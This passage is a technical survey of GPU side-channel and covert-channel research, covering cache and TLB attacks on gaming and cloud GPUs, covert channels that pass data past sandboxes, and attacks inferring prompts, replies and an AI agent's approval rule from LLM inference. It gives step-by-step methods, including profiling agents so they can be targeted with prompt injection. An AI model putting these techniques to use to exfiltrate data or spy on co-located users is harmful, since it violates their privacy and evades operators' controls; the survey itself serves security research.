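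However, Prime+Probe relies on timing, which is unreliable on a GPU whose clock speed varies. An RTX 3080 runs at 210 to 2,100 MHz. At full speed, a read that finds its data in the L2 cache takes about 530 cycles. At around 550 MHz, a read that goes to device memory takes about the same number, so an attacker who doesn't know the clock speed can't tell the two apart.

Zhang and colleagues avoided timing with an instruction called discard, which NVIDIA introduced in the Ampere generation. It removes a line from the L2 cache without saving any changes to device memory. Suppose a location in device memory holds a 0:

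1. The attacker writes a 1 to that location. The L2 cache now holds the 1, but device memory still holds the 0.
2. The victim takes its turn. If its data displace the attacker's line, the GPU first saves the 1 to device memory.
3. The attacker discards the line and reads the location again.

The attacker reads a 1 if the victim displaced the line, and a 0 if the line was still in the cache and the discard instruction threw the 1 away.

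This test alone wasn't very useful, because nearly every cache set seemed to have some activity after a context switch. The researchers therefore wrote to seven lines in each set and checked how many the victim had displaced, which gave each set a contention level from 0 to 7. For victims that use the cache heavily, they could write the seven lines and then read nine others, or reverse the order to detect higher levels of contention.

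The attacker also needs to know when the victim has had a turn. On Ampere GPUs, a sudden jump in the cycle counter shows this, but on the newer Ada Lovelace GPUs the counter stops during other programs' turns. Zhang and colleagues instead had one SM keep increasing a number while the spying SMs kept reading it. Each spying SM read an old copy from its own L1 cache, because the hardware doesn't keep the L1 caches consistent. The copy changed only after a context switch emptied the cache.

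In a test with 50 websites in Chrome, the attack identified the visited site with an average accuracy of 98.4% to 99.0% on three gaming cards. A classifier trained on one computer was 97.7% accurate on another with a different brand of the same card. Accuracy fell to 82.4% after seven days as the websites changed, although the correct site was still among the top three guesses about 93% of the time.

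### Letters on an on-screen keyboard

Zhang and colleagues also tried to read what a user typed on Ubuntu's on-screen keyboard. When the user presses a key, the keyboard highlights it and the system redraws only that part of the screen. Redrawing different keys therefore uses different places in GPU memory, which can affect different cache sets.

The classifier identified 98.1% of letters on an RTX 3080, 83.1% on an RTX 3060 and 67.7% on an RTX 4060. Random guessing would get 3.8%. The RTX 4060 probably scored lower because its L2 cache is much larger and the attackers could monitor only 1,472 of its 12,288 sets. Adding digits and the key that switches between letters and digits reduced accuracy on the RTX 3080 to 77.3%.

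The researchers then typed four common passwords at the login screen. On every card, the classifier identified more than half the keystrokes in each password, but never a whole password. This attack also depends on the keyboard occupying the same GPU memory as when the attacker trained the classifier. That is more likely after the computer has been idle, when users often have to log in again.

In both experiments, the attacker's program ran on the victim's computer. Zhang and colleagues expected the method to also work between virtual machines that share a GPU, but they did not test this.

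### Why the vGPU attack used TLBs

Jin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Invalidate+Compare, did attack across virtual machines. They targeted the last-level TLB instead of the L2 cache, on an NVIDIA A10 under vGPU.

Programs that take turns on a GPU don't compete for bandwidth, so an attacker needs an effect that lasts after the switch. A turn under vGPU is often long enough for a game or browser to replace everything in the L2 cache. More of the attacker's TLB entries survive, so the number left varies more with the victim's activity than the amount of the attacker's data left in the L2 cache does.

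TLBs were also easier to work with than the L2 cache. Earlier research had established which TLB set each virtual address belongs to, while the corresponding function for the L2 cache was unknown. Programs under vGPU also used the same virtual addresses on every run, even with address randomisation enabled, so the same program used the same TLB sets each time.

The main obstacle was the size of memory pages. To fill a TLB set, the attacker needs eight entries that all belong to it. Each entry covers 16 neighbouring pages, and consecutive entries are spread over all 256 sets. The attacker therefore needs a range of addresses large enough for eight entries in every set, even to be sure of filling just one:

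| Page size | Covered by one entry | Needed for 8 entries in each of 256 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 MB | 16 × 2 MB = 32 MB | 32 MB × 8 × 256 = 64 GB |
| 64 KB | 16 × 64 KB = 1 MB | 1 MB × 8 × 256 = 2 GB |

CUDA uses 2 MB pages, and under vGPU a program that reserves addresses takes up the same amount of device memory. An A10 has 24 GB, of which a virtual machine typically gets between 4 and 12 GB, so the attack is impossible with 2 MB pages.

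Graphics interfaces such as Vulkan, however, use 64 KB pages, and a CUDA program can import memory that Vulkan has allocated. Jin and colleagues checked whether the imported memory kept its small pages by reading through increasing amounts of it. The reads slowed sharply beyond 1 GB, where the address translations no longer fitted in the second-level TLB, and again beyond 2 GB, where they no longer fitted in the third. They expected this pattern from 64 KB pages. Importing memory this way also worked on rented machines at Microsoft Azure, Vultr and Alibaba Cloud.

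The L2 cache still made the attacker's timings vary, because it also stores parts of the page tables, and a missing TLB entry takes less time to replace when the necessary part is in the cache. In one test, the victim always displaced all eight entries of a set, but the attacker's measurements ranged from about 10,600 to 20,600 cycles. Emptying the L2 cache after filling the TLB narrowed the range to between 19,400 and 20,800 cycles, which made the attacker's count of displaced entries much more reliable. Checking all 256 sets and preparing them for the next round took about 0.1 ms, well within the shortest turn the researchers measured, about 1 ms.

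### Finding a hidden player in Counter-Strike 2

Cloud gaming is a common use of vGPU. In the shooting game Counter-Strike 2, players often hide behind obstacles to ambush opponents. Jin and colleagues imagined a victim who plays on a rented virtual machine. The attacker joins the same match from elsewhere and rents another virtual machine on the victim's GPU to monitor the TLB.

About 1.5 seconds of measurements clearly showed whether the victim was moving or standing still. A moving player sees new scenery, which the GPU has to draw, and this displaced more entries across many TLB sets.

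Finding the victim's hiding place was harder. Early versions of Counter-Strike drew opponents even when they were behind a wall, so an attacker could run behind the wall and look for extra work on the victim's computer. Counter-Strike 2 doesn't draw anything the player can't see, and someone running behind the wall made no visible difference to the TLB measurements. But counting how often particular TLB sets lost exactly four or five entries over several seconds revealed a small difference. The researchers suspect that the game still does a little GPU work to check whether the runner is hidden.

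The attacker checked six hiding places on each of four maps, with the victim in one of the six. At each place, the attacker measured the TLB for five seconds while approaching, and for another five while running behind the obstacle, in the direction the victim would be facing. On three maps, the difference between the two measurements was between 0.126 and 0.157 at the real hiding place and below 0.025 at the others. On the fourth, it was 0.062 at the real place and below 0.009 at the others.

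The attacker found the victim on all four maps, but first had to work out which TLB sets were useful on each one. The same sets kept working in later rounds, after restarts, and on another Windows 11 virtual machine. However, the paper reports only one difference for each hiding place, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how often it would fail in real matches.

### Web pages on a virtual desktop

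Jin and colleagues also identified web pages that a victim opened on a virtual desktop. They recorded traces of 100 websites in Microsoft's Edge browser on one virtual machine, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on 20 traces per site from another machine. Its accuracy was 91%, compared with 92.3% when the training and test traces came from the same machine. An attacker can therefore train the classifier on their own virtual machine instead of the victim's.

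The classifier recognised 44 of the sites every time. For the two worst, it was right only 45% of the time, and it tended to confuse related sites such as outlook.com and live.com. Overall accuracy was lower than Invalidate+Compare's, but the list had twice as many sites, and the attacker needed no program on the victim's machine.

These experiments ran on the researchers' own server, set up like one of Azure's A10 machines. To see how much noise a real cloud would add, they also recorded TLB activity on rented machines at Azure and Alibaba Cloud, and saw very little from other customers. So little noise would make a victim's activity easier to recognise, but it may just mean that few others were using those GPUs at the time.

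### NVIDIA's replies and possible fixes

NVIDIA asked Jin and colleagues to keep their findings confidential, then lifted the embargo in March 2025 after deciding that the issue was not a bug. It said newer GPU architectures would isolate TLBs better, but that does not help customers on existing A10s. NVIDIA could clear the TLB after every turn, but each program would then have to rebuild its entries through slow page-table walks. The researchers doubted that clearing it would be practical.

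Zhang and colleagues proposed clearing the L2 cache at each context switch. They expected the overhead to be limited because switches are usually milliseconds apart, but they didn't measure it. Clearing the cache would not stop attacks on the TLB, and clearing the cache or the TLB would not hide how long a program's turn lasts.

The scheduler could hide this by giving every program turns of equal length, whether or not it has enough work to fill them. vGPU already has settings that do something similar. When Jin and colleagues used them, the other virtual machine's turns were nearly constant in length. Under the default setting, the lengths varied widely, as they did on Azure and Vultr. An attack like TIMESLICE-SANDWICH might therefore work between virtual machines on those clouds, although Kim and colleagues tested it only between programs on one computer.

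NVIDIA acknowledged TIMESLICE-SANDWICH too, but told the researchers that such attacks are hard to eliminate without a large loss of performance. NVIDIA advised customers with very sensitive work to use MIG or its confidential-computing feature to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU resources. With MIG, an attacker in one instance can't measure the turns of a victim in another, though instances still shared the last-level TLB in the first generation of MIG.

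## How can two cooperating programs on one GPU pass data in secret?

Unlike the victims in the attacks described so far, the sender in a covert channel leaks information on purpose, by slowing the receiver down in a pattern the receiver can decode. Researchers have built such channels from caches, TLBs, arithmetic units and the links between SMs and the L2 cache. The fastest, from November 2026, carries 44 million bits per second, which would move a gigabyte in about three minutes.

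Suppose a company runs a supplier's database program without network access. Malicious code in that program could secretly send records to a second program that shares the GPU and has a network connection. Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh, in *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs* (2017), note that a covert channel can also get data past a sandbox or past software that tracks where sensitive data goes.

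### What the two programs have to arrange

All the designs involve the same steps:

1. The programs agree in advance on a resource, such as one set of a cache.
2. They get the GPU to place them where they share it. For a cache inside an SM, they must be on the same SM. For the last-level TLB, any two SMs will do.
3. They synchronise, so that the receiver knows where one bit ends and the next begins.
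4. For each bit, the sender either uses the resource heavily or stays idle. Heavy use usually means 1.
5. The receiver times its own use of the resource and compares the result with a threshold, which it has to calibrate for that GPU.
6. They deal with errors, either by spending longer on each bit or by adding an error-correcting code.

A program can't choose its SM, but NVIDIA's scheduler is predictable. Naghibijouybari and colleagues launched pairs of kernels in many configurations and had each block record its SM's number. The scheduler assigned the first kernel's blocks to the SMs in turn, then placed the second kernel's blocks in the remaining space. So if two kernels of 15 small blocks each run on a Tesla K40C, a data-centre GPU with 15 SMs, every SM gets one block from each kernel.

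### Caches and arithmetic units

The 2017 experiments began with the constant caches, which hold data that kernels only read. These caches are small, so they are easy to fill. On the K40C, each SM has a 2 KB first-level constant cache with eight sets of four lines. To send a 1, the sender fills one set with its own data. The receiver then takes about 112 cycles to reread its own lines, compared with 49 if the sender did nothing, so a threshold near the middle separates the two.

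At first, the researchers relaunched both kernels for every bit. This kept the programs synchronized, but launching a kernel is slow, and each bit took 20 repetitions to make sure that the kernels overlapped. With fewer repetitions, the kernels sometimes failed to overlap and the receiver got bits wrong. The channel carried 42 kbit/s (thousand bits per second).

The researchers then kept both kernels running and used two more cache sets for a handshake. The sender fills one set to signal that a bit is coming, and the receiver fills the other to signal that it is ready. The sender waits for this reply before either filling the cache set that carries the data or leaving it alone. If a signal doesn't arrive in time, the waiting program repeats its previous step, so the two can't wait for each other forever. This raised the rate to 75 kbit/s.

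The handshake left six of the eight sets for data, and different threads could use them at the same time. Sending six bits per round gave 285 kbit/s, only 3.8 times the single-bit rate, probably because the threads competed for access to the cache. The researchers then ran a sender and receiver on all 15 SMs and reached 4.25 Mbit/s (million bits per second) without errors.

If the two kernels can't run on the same SM, they can communicate through the second-level constant cache, which all the SMs share. The basic version of this channel carried about 20 kbit/s. Sending data through several cache sets at once was up to eight times faster.

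Another channel used the special function units, which compute functions such as sines. On the K40C, the receiver took 18 cycles to compute a sine when the sender was idle and 24 when the sender was computing sines too. Warps delayed each other only if they shared a warp scheduler, the circuit that picks which warp issues its next instruction. Each SM has four of these schedulers, so the programs could send four bits at once. This raised the rate on one SM from 24 to 84 kbit/s, and using all 15 SMs raised it to 1.2 Mbit/s.

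The sender could signal by slowing the receiver down with atomic operations, which read and update a value in one indivisible step, because the GPU has few units for them. Ordinary reads and writes to device memory didn't work because the memory had too much bandwidth for the sender to slow the receiver down reliably.

In all these tests, both kernels belonged to one process, because the researchers wanted a single method that also worked on an older GPU. The results therefore show that kernels can signal to each other within a process, but not whether they can do so across processes. Later experiments with MPS settled that question.

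### The TLB, with and without MPS

Nayak, B. and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)managed*, used the last-level TLB of a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card with 11 GB of memory.

The channel depends on unified virtual memory, a CUDA feature that lets the CPU and GPU use the same addresses and moves pages between them as needed. Nayak and colleagues discovered that this feature uses 64 KB pages instead of the usual 2 MB. As in the vGPU attack on the A10, the page size determined whether the method was possible. The TLB has 1,025 entries, each covering 16 neighbouring pages. At 64 KB per page, that is about 1 GB, which a program can easily allocate, whereas 2 MB pages would bring the total to over 32 GB, about three times the card's memory.

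To get past the two smaller TLBs, each signal uses 17 addresses, one more than the first level can hold. All 17 map to one set of the second-level TLB, and that set holds only eight. In the last level they map to three sets, with six addresses in each of two sets and five in the third. Each of these sets also holds eight, so when the sender and receiver both use six addresses in a set, the 12 entries don't fit and the receiver loses some of its own. In this design, the sender accesses its addresses to send a 0 and stays idle to send a 1.

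Each sender-receiver pair needs one group of addresses for data and two for a handshake, which together occupy nine TLB sets. The TLB has 128 sets, so 14 pairs can work in parallel.

Under ordinary time slicing, the channel carried between about 200 bit/s and just over 2 kbit/s, depending on the number of pairs. With MPS, it reached 81 kbit/s, about 40 times the highest time-sliced rate. Without MPS, the GPU has to switch from one program to the other and back for every bit, and a switch can take hundreds of microseconds. If all 14 pairs are working, each pair sends one bit every 7 milliseconds at 2 kbit/s and one every 0.17 milliseconds at 81 kbit/s.

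MPS also reduced errors. Context switches can disturb the TLB before the receiver checks it, and without MPS the error rate rose as messages got longer. MPS helps this channel, but it defeats TIMESLICE-SANDWICH against CUDA victims.

The rates are the best error-free results from 100 runs with each number of pairs, and each pair sent only 20 bits per run. A long transfer would probably be slower. Nayak and colleagues also tested the channel in a real program by adding a sender to a GPU database library. While the library inserted 1,000 rows into a table, the sender leaked some of them, one 24-byte row per pair. Error rates were again low with MPS. Fourteen rows contain 2,688 bits, which would take about 33 milliseconds to send at the peak rate.

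### The on-chip network

The sender and receiver take turns using a cache or TLB, but they can use a shared link at the same time. In *Network-on-Chip Microarchitecture-based Covert Channel in GPUs* (2021), Ahn, Kim and colleagues built a shared-link channel on a V100, a data-centre GPU with 80 SMs.

Each pair of SMs shares one link towards the L2 cache. When both SMs in a pair wrote to the L2 cache continuously, each took twice as long as it did alone. Writes from any other single SM had no effect. To send a 1, the sender writes heavily to the L2 cache, and the receiver, on the other SM of the pair, detects the delay in its own requests.

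The scheduler makes it easy to place the sender and receiver on the same pair of SMs, because it gives every pair one block before it gives any pair a second. With 40 pairs, if the sender launches 40 blocks and the receiver then launches 40, every pair gets one block from each.

Ahn and colleagues synchronised the two programs with the cycle counters inside the SMs. The counters of two SMs in the same pair differed by fewer than five cycles on average, while a request to the L2 cache takes 200 to 250 cycles. The programs could therefore use the same slot length and count slots independently, without a handshake. Small timing errors still added up, so after a set number of bits both programs waited until the last digits of their counters reached an agreed value.

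The sender also had to produce enough traffic. When a warp's 32 threads read or write neighbouring addresses, the GPU merges their requests into one. The error rate was above 50% in this case, because a single request from the sender can easily fail to coincide with the receiver's. Scattering the sender's addresses made each warp issue 32 separate requests, which reduced the error rate to about 10%. Scattering the receiver's addresses too reduced it to about 0.1%.

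One pair of SMs carried about 1 Mbit/s with almost no errors. All 40 pairs together carried about 24 Mbit/s, a little over half of what 40 independent pairs would carry, partly because the programs then needed five memory operations per bit instead of four to keep errors negligible.

If the sender and receiver can't share a pair, they can use the link shared by a larger cluster of pairs. The V100 has six such clusters, each with six or seven pairs. A cluster's link has more spare capacity than a pair's, so the sender needs several pairs to slow the receiver down. It uses reads because writes cause little contention on this link. One cluster carried about 800 kbit/s. All six together carried just under 4 Mbit/s with an error rate of about 3%, which corresponds to a channel capacity of about 3.2 Mbit/s.

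Ahn and colleagues also sent two bits per slot by using four levels of traffic: none, a quarter, half or full. This raised the data rate by a factor of about 1.6 but also raised the error rate. They ran most tests with two kernels in one process, then confirmed that the channel was just as fast between separate processes under MPS. Similar experiments on a V100 rented from Amazon gave the same findings.

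### The load/store unit

Han and Talbot found two faster channels in the load/store unit, the part of an SM that carries out a warp's reads and writes. They ran the sender and receiver as separate processes under MPS, with one of each on every SM.

The faster channel uses the tag lookup, in which the unit checks whether the lines a warp requests are in the L1 cache. The unit has four lookup circuits, and each can check one line per cycle. A hash of the line's address determines which circuit checks it. Looking up 32 lines for a warp takes 8 cycles if they are spread evenly over the four circuits, and 32 cycles if they all go to the same one. Other warps can't use the three idle circuits in the meantime, because the four circuits together handle only one read instruction at a time for the whole SM.

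A sender that knows the hash can choose 32 lines that all go to one circuit, to delay the receiver as much as possible. Han and Talbot worked out the hash by timing reads of randomly chosen pairs of lines. A read took exactly one cycle longer when both lines went to the same circuit, and about 160 pairs were enough to determine the hash. The V100 and A100 use the same hash, but the H100 uses a different one.

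The other channel uses bank conflicts, the delays that occur when a warp needs different words from the same bank of on-chip memory. An SM can serve two such reads at once, so the sender runs two series of them to keep both paths busy. In 2017, Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that one kernel's bank conflicts had little measurable effect on another kernel. The results may differ because the GPUs were different, or because Han and Talbot's sender kept both paths busy.

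The programs synchronise using the GPU's global timer, without exchanging signals. Both wait for a start time they agreed on beforehand and divide the time after that into slots of a few microseconds. The sender repeats its message in a loop, and the receiver times its own reads until it has at least one measurement for every bit. The receiver then averages the measurements for each bit and uses the median of these averages as the threshold between ones and zeros, separately for each SM. This avoids a calibration phase, but it works well only if the message contains about as many ones as zeros.

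The tag-lookup channel reached 20.0 Mbit/s on the V100, 27.0 on the A100 and 44.0 on the H100. The bank channel reached 11.4, 18.0 and 29.3 Mbit/s. All error rates were below 1%, and at equal speed the tag-lookup channel made 10 to 100 times fewer errors than the bank channel. The rates rose with each generation because newer GPUs have more SMs and work with shorter slots. For the bank channel, the shortest slot that kept a typical SM's error rate below 1% was 7 microseconds on the V100, 6 on the A100 and 4 on the H100.

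### Why GPU channels are fast, and what slows them down

A GPU contains many copies of the same hardware, and a covert channel can send different bits through each copy at the same time. The 2017 cache channel sent 285 kbit/s through each SM of the K40C. The tag-lookup channel sends about 333 kbit/s through each SM of the H100, only 17% more. Its total rate is about ten times higher mainly because the H100 has 132 SMs and the K40C has 15. For comparison, Ahn and colleagues list a channel through a CPU's last-level cache that carried 600 kbit/s with an error rate below 1%.

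A third program can interfere by taking up room on the SMs, so that the sender and receiver aren't placed together. It can also use the same resource as they do, which delays the receiver when the sender is idle or displaces the receiver's data. The sender and receiver then have to use more measurements per bit or more error correction, and both reduce the rate. If interference raised the error rate of a 24 Mbit/s channel to 10%, its capacity would fall to about 12.7 Mbit/s. Ahn and colleagues expected their channel to fail completely if a third program pushed its data out of the L2 cache, because the slower and less regular accesses to device memory would hide the signal.

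The sender and receiver can try to keep other programs from running alongside them. On the K40C, Naghibijouybari and colleagues had the receiver reserve all of an SM's shared memory, the on-chip memory that a block's threads use to exchange data. The sender needed none, so it still fit, but a third kernel that used shared memory had to wait. Extra kernels could use up other resources, such as room for threads. When the researchers ran Rodinia benchmarks alongside the cache channel, there were still no transmission errors. Nayak and colleagues suggested filling unused SMs with dummy blocks for the same purpose.

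These methods work best when the sender and receiver start before other programs. If another program already occupies the SMs, the sender and receiver have to wait for room. Reserving a whole GPU could also attract attention, since other users' work would stall.

### Rates and transfer times

The table lists the highest reported rates. One is for a channel in *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that uses device memory on recent gaming cards. The memory counts how often programs open rows in each bank. When a bank's count gets high, the memory does extra refreshes that delay access to that bank. Two programs with data in the same bank can therefore affect each other's timing.

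| Resource | GPU | Rate | Errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB, time slicing | GTX 1080 Ti | About 0.2 to 2 kbit/s | None in the best runs | Nayak and colleagues |
| Second-level constant cache, one set | Tesla K40C | About 20 kbit/s | None | Naghibijouybari and colleagues |
| Last-level TLB, MPS | GTX 1080 Ti | 81 kbit/s | None in the best runs | Nayak and colleagues |
| Memory refresh, one bank | GeForce RTX cards | Over 400 kbit/s | 0.03% | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
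| Special function units | Tesla K40C | 1.2 Mbit/s | Not reported | Naghibijouybari and colleagues |
| Links of six clusters | V100 | Just under 4 Mbit/s | About 3% | Ahn and colleagues |
| First-level constant cache | Tesla K40C | 4.25 Mbit/s | None | Naghibijouybari and colleagues |
| Links of 40 SM pairs | V100 | About 24 Mbit/s | Negligible | Ahn and colleagues |
| On-chip memory banks | H100 | 29.3 Mbit/s | Below 1% | Han and Talbot |
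| Tag lookup | H100 | 44.0 Mbit/s | Below 1% | Han and Talbot |

The GPUs in the table span about a decade, so it doesn't rank the methods fairly. A newer GPU with more SMs would probably speed up the 2017 channels too. Channels that cross a stronger boundary are much slower. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, reached about 8.5 kbit/s between MIG instances, and Song and colleagues reached 20 to 50 bit/s between separate GPUs.

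At 200 bit/s, the slowest single-GPU rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 1.3 seconds and sending a 1 GB file would take about 463 days. At 44 Mbit/s, the key would take about 6 microseconds and the file about 3 minutes, not counting the time to launch the programs and synchronise them.

An error rate of 1% would leave two or three wrong bits in a typical copy of the key. The attacker could correct up to three errors by trying every possibility, about 2.8 million keys. The file would need an error-correcting code, and even an ideal one would lengthen the transfer from 182 seconds to about 198.

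## What can a co-located program learn about language-model inference?

The attacks on neural networks described so far mostly identify the network. With a language model, an attacker is more likely to want to know what a user asked and what the model answered. A program on the same GPU can often estimate the length of both. It can learn much more if the model reads different parts of memory for different text, as many recent models do. In laboratory tests, researchers have inferred the illness a prompt mentioned, most of the tokens in a reply, and whether an AI agent had instructions to ask before acting. The attackers in these tests knew a lot in advance, and none of the tests used a server that processes many users' requests together.

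### Prefill and decode

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in each layer. These are kept in the KV cache. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through all the layers, but the model reuses the KV cache instead of processing the earlier text again.

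During prefill, the GPU fetches a weight and uses it for many tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. During decode, it fetches the same weights for a single token and spends much of its time waiting for memory. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with Llama-3-8B on an A100. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of the model's weights, did about 95 arithmetic operations per byte fetched in prefill and about 8 in decode.

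A co-located program can therefore detect a short, dense burst of activity, followed by a long series of nearly identical steps. It can infer the length of the prompt from the duration of the burst. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that prefill took about 0.03 ms longer for each token that wasn't already in the KV cache, so 4,000 new tokens would add about 120 ms. The program can infer the length of the answer from the number of steps. If each step takes 0.06 seconds, 18 seconds of decode means about 300 tokens. Gu and colleagues inferred sequence lengths even across MIG instances, which are partitions of one GPU, and Song and colleagues estimated answer lengths from another GPU's traffic to host memory.

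### Why some models leak more than length

In a dense model, every token uses all the weights, and attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, reads the whole KV cache. Two prompts of the same length therefore cause nearly the same memory accesses, whatever they are about.

Two common ways of saving work make the GPU's memory reads depend on the text. Sparse attention reads only the stored tokens that seem relevant to the current one. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large feed-forward layer with many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

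The router's choices can carry more than enough information to identify a token. The open model gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, which allows 35,960 combinations per layer. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) estimated the total entropy of these choices at 206 bits per token. The true figure is lower because the layers' choices are correlated, but identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits.

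### Which stored tokens does the model read?

In *SPARLEAK*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) attacked sparse attention in LongChat-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They ran each model with three kinds of sparse attention on an NVIDIA L20, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory. The attacker's program ran on the same undivided GPU with ordinary user rights.

It monitored the KV cache of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a service puts before every user's question. The researchers assumed that these instructions were public and that their keys and values stayed in the same memory between requests. A question about asthma makes the model consult different parts of the instructions from a question about obesity. The attack has five steps:

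1. Before the attack, the attacker finds addresses in its own memory that compete with each page of the system prompt's KV cache for room in the L2 cache and the TLB.
2. During prefill, it uses Invalidate+Compare, the timer-free attack on the L2 cache described earlier, to estimate how often the model reads each page. The model processes the question's tokens together, so the attacker gets only totals.
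3. During decode, it uses Prime+Probe on the TLB (which Chen and colleagues call Evict+Reload), with one round for about every step of the model. A slow read suggests that the model used the corresponding page for that token. Because the rounds don't line up exactly with the model's steps, the attacker takes a majority vote over neighbouring ones.
4. Each page holds several tokens, so the attacker estimates which of them the model read. In prefill, a few tokens usually account for most of the reads of a busy page. In decode, the tokens that the model selects tend to be close together.
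5. Classifiers turn the estimates into a guess about the question or about the next token of the answer.

In one configuration of LLaMA3-8B, the attacker identified the illness in 66.5% of questions from page readings alone and in 88.4% when the fourth step added estimates for single tokens.

On average, the attack identified 90.9% of the attributes of users' questions and 87.3% of the tokens in the answers. The attributes came from medical, financial and legal questions, and the attacker always had a list of possible values, such as two genders, eight blood types, 20 locations, 60 illnesses or 70 financial entities. Accuracy averaged about 98% for gender and 87% for the financial entities. The lowest single result was 55.2%, for blood type with one version of LLaMA3-8B, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For the answers, the attacker chose only from tokens that had appeared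 in its training examples for the same task, not from the model's full vocabulary.

In the main tests, the attacker also knew the model's weights and sparse-attention settings. The attacker ran its own copy of the model on 5,000 questions and recorded 2,000 or 3,000 answers to train the classifiers. Chen and colleagues then tried an attacker who didn't have the weights but could send questions to the victim's service while spying on its GPU. The success rates were almost the same, at 91.0% and 86.7%. Spying slowed the victim by less than 8%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation.

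The leak is hard to remove without giving up some of the benefit of sparse attention. Replacing 30% of the selected tokens with random ones lowered the attack's average success rate against LLaMA3-8B from 90% to 73%, but it also lowered the model's ROUGE score, which measures how closely its answers match reference texts, from 0.48 to 0.16.

### Which experts run?

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, on an RTX A6000 workstation GPU. For each token, the model uses 6 of the 64 experts in a layer.

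During prefill, the software sorts the prompt's tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another. An attacker can find out how many tokens each expert received, but not which ones. Ding and colleagues estimated these counts from the number of threads each of the victim's kernels used, which they read with Nsight, NVIDIA's profiling tool. The thread counts had a correlation of 0.993 with the true token counts. This is closer to reading a log of the victim's work than to measuring contention. Nsight needed no administrator rights on their machine, but the method fails where an operator blocks such profiling.

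During decode, each layer runs only the experts chosen for one token. The attacker clears the TLB, lets the model produce a token, and times a read from each expert's weights. A fast read means the model has just used that expert, because the address translation for its weights is back in the TLB. This only works if attacker and victim share one copy of the weights in memory, which separate customers normally don't do. The method identified 94.3% of the experts correctly. Neighbouring experts partly share TLB entries, so if experts 60 and 62 are active, expert 61 seems active too.

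The attacker cleared the TLB by reading a 4 GB buffer, assuming that the TLB covers about 2 GB, which is difficult to reconcile with other research. With the 2 MB pages that the paper describes, 4 GB would fill only 128 entries, but Jin and colleagues found 2,048 entries in the A10, a GPU of the same generation. The buffer may have used smaller pages, but the paper doesn't say so.

The complete attack on the GPU inferred private details from 99.8% of short medical prompts and recovered 82.5% of the tokens in the model's replies. (The 92.8% for replies in the paper's abstract comes from a separate attack on a CPU.) The 99.8% figure depends heavily on the prompts, which all followed a known template. In a test that recorded the experts' loads directly from the model, a classifier choosing from 116 illnesses was right 99.9% of the time with short templated prompts and 56.5% with short free text,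 compared with 0.9% for guessing. In free text, the other words also affect which experts run, which obscures the effect of the illness.

The model's design also matters. The same test on free text identified just 9.5% of illnesses on TinyMixtral, which has only four large experts per layer.

The recovered replies were readable, but some errors changed details that an attacker might want. In the paper's samples, the year 1999 became 1989 and the Four Seasons Hotel became the "Sixhour Hotel". These samples were recovered from expert choices recorded directly from the model, so a real attack would add more errors.

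### An agent's approval rule

The choice of experts can also reveal instructions that the model processed before the attacker started measuring. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as deleting files or sending messages. Its system prompt told it either to ask the user before any consequential action or to act without asking. An attacker who knows which agents act without asking can target them with prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read.

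The agent ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on an A100. Both versions of the rule had the same number of tokens and were already in the KV cache. The model processed the same task under each version. Because the task's tokens attend to the cached rule, the two versions led to different choices of experts. The software ran each selected expert as separate work, so the number of distinct experts affected how long the task took. In the first experiment, for each of the 24 tasks, the model was slower under the version that made it use more distinct experts.

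The attacker measured this with the counting loop from TIMESLICE-SANDWICH. For each task, it first recorded how the GPU behaved under each rule. It then averaged its measurements of two victim requests and chose the rule whose recording was closer to that average.

The largest experiment covered 120 scenarios in six areas, such as deletion, network access and credentials. When the user had not approved the action, the attacker identified the rule with 94.17% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for the two rules), compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker was also right 88.82% of the time on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both rules, so the timing revealed information about the rule that the agent's decision did not.

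However, the attack was easy to notice because it raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. Longer pauses between measurements reduced the response time to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%. The attacker also had to know the exact tasks and their order. The victim handled one request at a time, and no third program ran on its part of the GPU.

Many servers use fused kernels, which process the selected experts together. Fu and colleagues examined such kernels in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and found that all 360 decode steps launched the same sequence of 216 kernels. This removes the most obvious difference between steps, but Fu and colleagues did not run their attack on vLLM, and it measured prefill rather than decode. In another test, they removed the rule from the prompt and had a separate program apply it to the model's proposed actions.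 The classifier then did no better than guessing.

### Known candidates and new text

These success rates answer questions of very different difficulty:

| Source | What the attacker infers | Candidates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Approval rule | 2 | 94.17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Attribute of a question | 2 to 70 | 90.9% |
| Ding and colleagues | Details in a templated prompt | Up to 116 | 99.8% |
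| Chen and colleagues | Tokens of an answer | Tokens from similar answers | 87.3% |
| Ding and colleagues | Tokens of an answer | 39,867 | 82.5% |
| Nuriyev and Kulp | Tokens of ordinary web text | 201,088 | 91.2%, from perfect traces |

The first three results identify an item on a known list, as fingerprinting does, while the last three reconstruct text the attacker hasn't seen, though always from known tokens. Reconstruction works less well on unfamiliar subjects. When Ding and colleagues trained their classifier on financial answers and tested it on medical ones, it recovered 76.0% of the tokens, compared with 91.5% when trained on medical answers. Both figures use expert choices recorded directly from the model.

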